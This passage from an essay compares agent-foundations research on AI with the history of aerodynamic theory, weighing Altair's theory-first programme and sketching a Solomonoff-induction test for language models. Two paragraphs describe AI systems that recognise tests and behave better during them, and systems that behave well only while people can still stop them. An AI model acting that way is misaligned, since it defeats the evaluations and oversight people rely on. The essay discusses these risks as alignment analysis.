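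Altair has no measurable predictions to judge yet. He told his critics that after a little over three years he had no theory that made strong claims and might need a few more years. Once he has a theory, he intends to work out how to apply it. A wait of this length is not unusual, since Prandtl needed about six years to get his theory to agree clearly with measurements. But Prandtl's group was comparing calculations with observation within two years, and Kutta had started from Lilienthal's measurements. Altair does not start from such a measurement because he thinks he already has the facts he needs but does not yet understand them.

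It is also unclear where the theory is supposed to apply. Altair wrote in his essay that experiments on existing AI models would not help him, because the models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand. But in the discussion he said he was aiming for testable predictions about current and near-future systems. An anonymous critic asked why anyone should trust such a theory for future AI if it did not apply to people or present models. The question is fair. Engineers trusted Prandtl's formulas for new wings because the formulas had worked for wings they had already tested.

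Altair leaves out the details of real machines on the grounds that agency, like computation, does not depend on what a system is made of. Alan Turing worked out his theory of computation in 1936 without doing experiments, and Altair hopes that a theory of agents can be developed in a similar way. His critic replied that computation may be an exception, one of the few intuitive ideas with a neat mathematical definition. Other commenters added that Turing had been trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, not to build better computers. Altair's reason is also less specific than Prandtl's, since Prandtl could work out from the boundary layer when he could ignore friction and when he could not.

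Altair's case against experiments resembles Bairstow's programme of 1923. He argues that researchers already know the underlying laws of AI systems, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out the consequences. Bairstow thought the same about viscous flow. He was right about the equations, but solutions that engineers could use came only decades later and still depend on measurements. Mateusz Bagiński, who sympathised with Altair, thought the study of agents might resemble that of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour.

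Cole Wyeth offered an example of a prediction that had already come true. It concerns Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can fully carry out. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and weights a program of ℓ bits by 2^(−ℓ), so short programs count most. Wyeth had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting data drawn from this mixture of programs from only the data in their prompt, without extra training. He reported that they apparently are, but called the evidence "very loose".

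The mathematics would support a stricter test. Suppose that an experimenter produces a long sequence of symbols with a program of ℓ bits:

1. This program alone gives the sequence a weight of at least 2^(−ℓ), however long the sequence becomes.
2. The total weight of the sequence is also the product of the probabilities that the method assigned to each correct symbol in turn.
3. Write each of these probabilities as 1 − e, where e is the error at that step. The natural logarithm of 1 − e is never greater than −e, so the sum of all the errors cannot exceed ℓ ln 2.

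For a program of 100 bits, the errors can never add up to more than about 69, even over a million symbols. Someone guessing between two equally likely symbols would pass that total after 139 symbols. An experimenter could add up a language model's errors on the same sequence and see how close it comes to the ideal. The limit is approximate because changing the programming language can add a fixed number of bits to the program's length. Even so, this kind of test would quantify "reasonably well", and repeating it with longer programs would show at what length the model stops resembling the ideal.

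### Differences between wings and AI systems

Researchers could test wing sections cheaply on scale models, and they could use the Reynolds number to judge when the results would apply to a larger wing. AI researchers can also test small AI models cheaply and predict some of the overall scores of larger ones, but they have no equivalent number for judging when two models will behave alike. Scaling up is also ambiguous in AI, because developers can increase a model's size, its training data or the quality of human supervision, and each choice may produce a different system.

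A wing behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI system may not. One critic of the comparison with the Wrights imagined aeroplanes that flew safely until people had invented jet engines, and then all crashed at once. Suppose that an AI system passes 300 tests in a row. If it failed 1 per cent of the time, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing this (0.99^300), so a tester could be fairly confident that its true failure rate is below 1 per cent. But if the system can recognise a test and behaves better during one, the 300 passes don't show how it will behave elsewhere.

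People could also measure and fly wings before they had a good theory of them. Altair says the powerful agents that concern him do not exist yet, and he thinks building one to study it would be too dangerous. He wrote this in August 2025, and the argument weakens as existing systems carry out longer tasks on their own.

Engineers wanted a better theory of lift so that they could build better aeroplanes, and it helped them do so. Some of MIRI's researchers fear that anyone who came to understand AI systems well enough to align them would also learn how to make them more powerful, probably before learning how to align them. If they are right, a usable theory of AI could be dangerous, a problem that Prandtl's critics did not raise about lift.

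### When a failure cannot be repeated

These differences make the case for rigour stronger in AI than it was in aeronautics. Circulation theory could not predict the stall, and designers accepted this because they could stall a model in a wind tunnel. Crashes killed people, including the passenger in one of Orville Wright's early demonstrations, but the survivors could correct the design and try again.

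MIRI's researchers argue that the most important test of an advanced AI system comes when people can no longer stop it, so any theory of its behaviour has to be right the first time. Earlier tests cannot fully reproduce that situation, because a system that people can still stop may behave well for that reason alone. Similarly, making a man the mock dictator of a town whose residents can overrule him is a poor test of what he would do with a real army.

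A theory can also do well in thousands of tests and then fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics is accurate enough for most engineering, but a satellite navigation system that relied on it alone would accumulate errors of up to 10 kilometres a day. Prandtl's group could find the limits of lifting-line theory by testing very short wings. When testing past a theory's limits would be too dangerous, researchers have to work out those limits beforehand, which takes a theory more like the one Bairstow wanted.

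However, proof gives less protection than this argument suggests. Kelvin's theorem is exact, but British mathematicians drew the wrong conclusions about wings from it because air does not meet its conditions at a solid surface. People could make the same mistake by applying a theorem about idealized agents to real ones. Altair says he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, but he has no measurements to check them against. He mentions the nuclear physicists who got their first detonations mostly right as an example of theory that worked without repeated failures. Those physicists had first measured how neutrons behave in many smaller experiments, so their method was closer to the Wrights' than to pure deduction.

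Developing a rigorous theory also takes time. MIRI's leaders have concluded that their own alignment research failed, and at last report they knew of no new direction worth pursuing. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair writes that he works on theory because it suits his abilities, but that most additional people would do more good by helping to slow the development and use of AI. His advice is consistent with his view of theory, since researchers need more time if only a rigorous theory would be safe enough and nobody has one yet.
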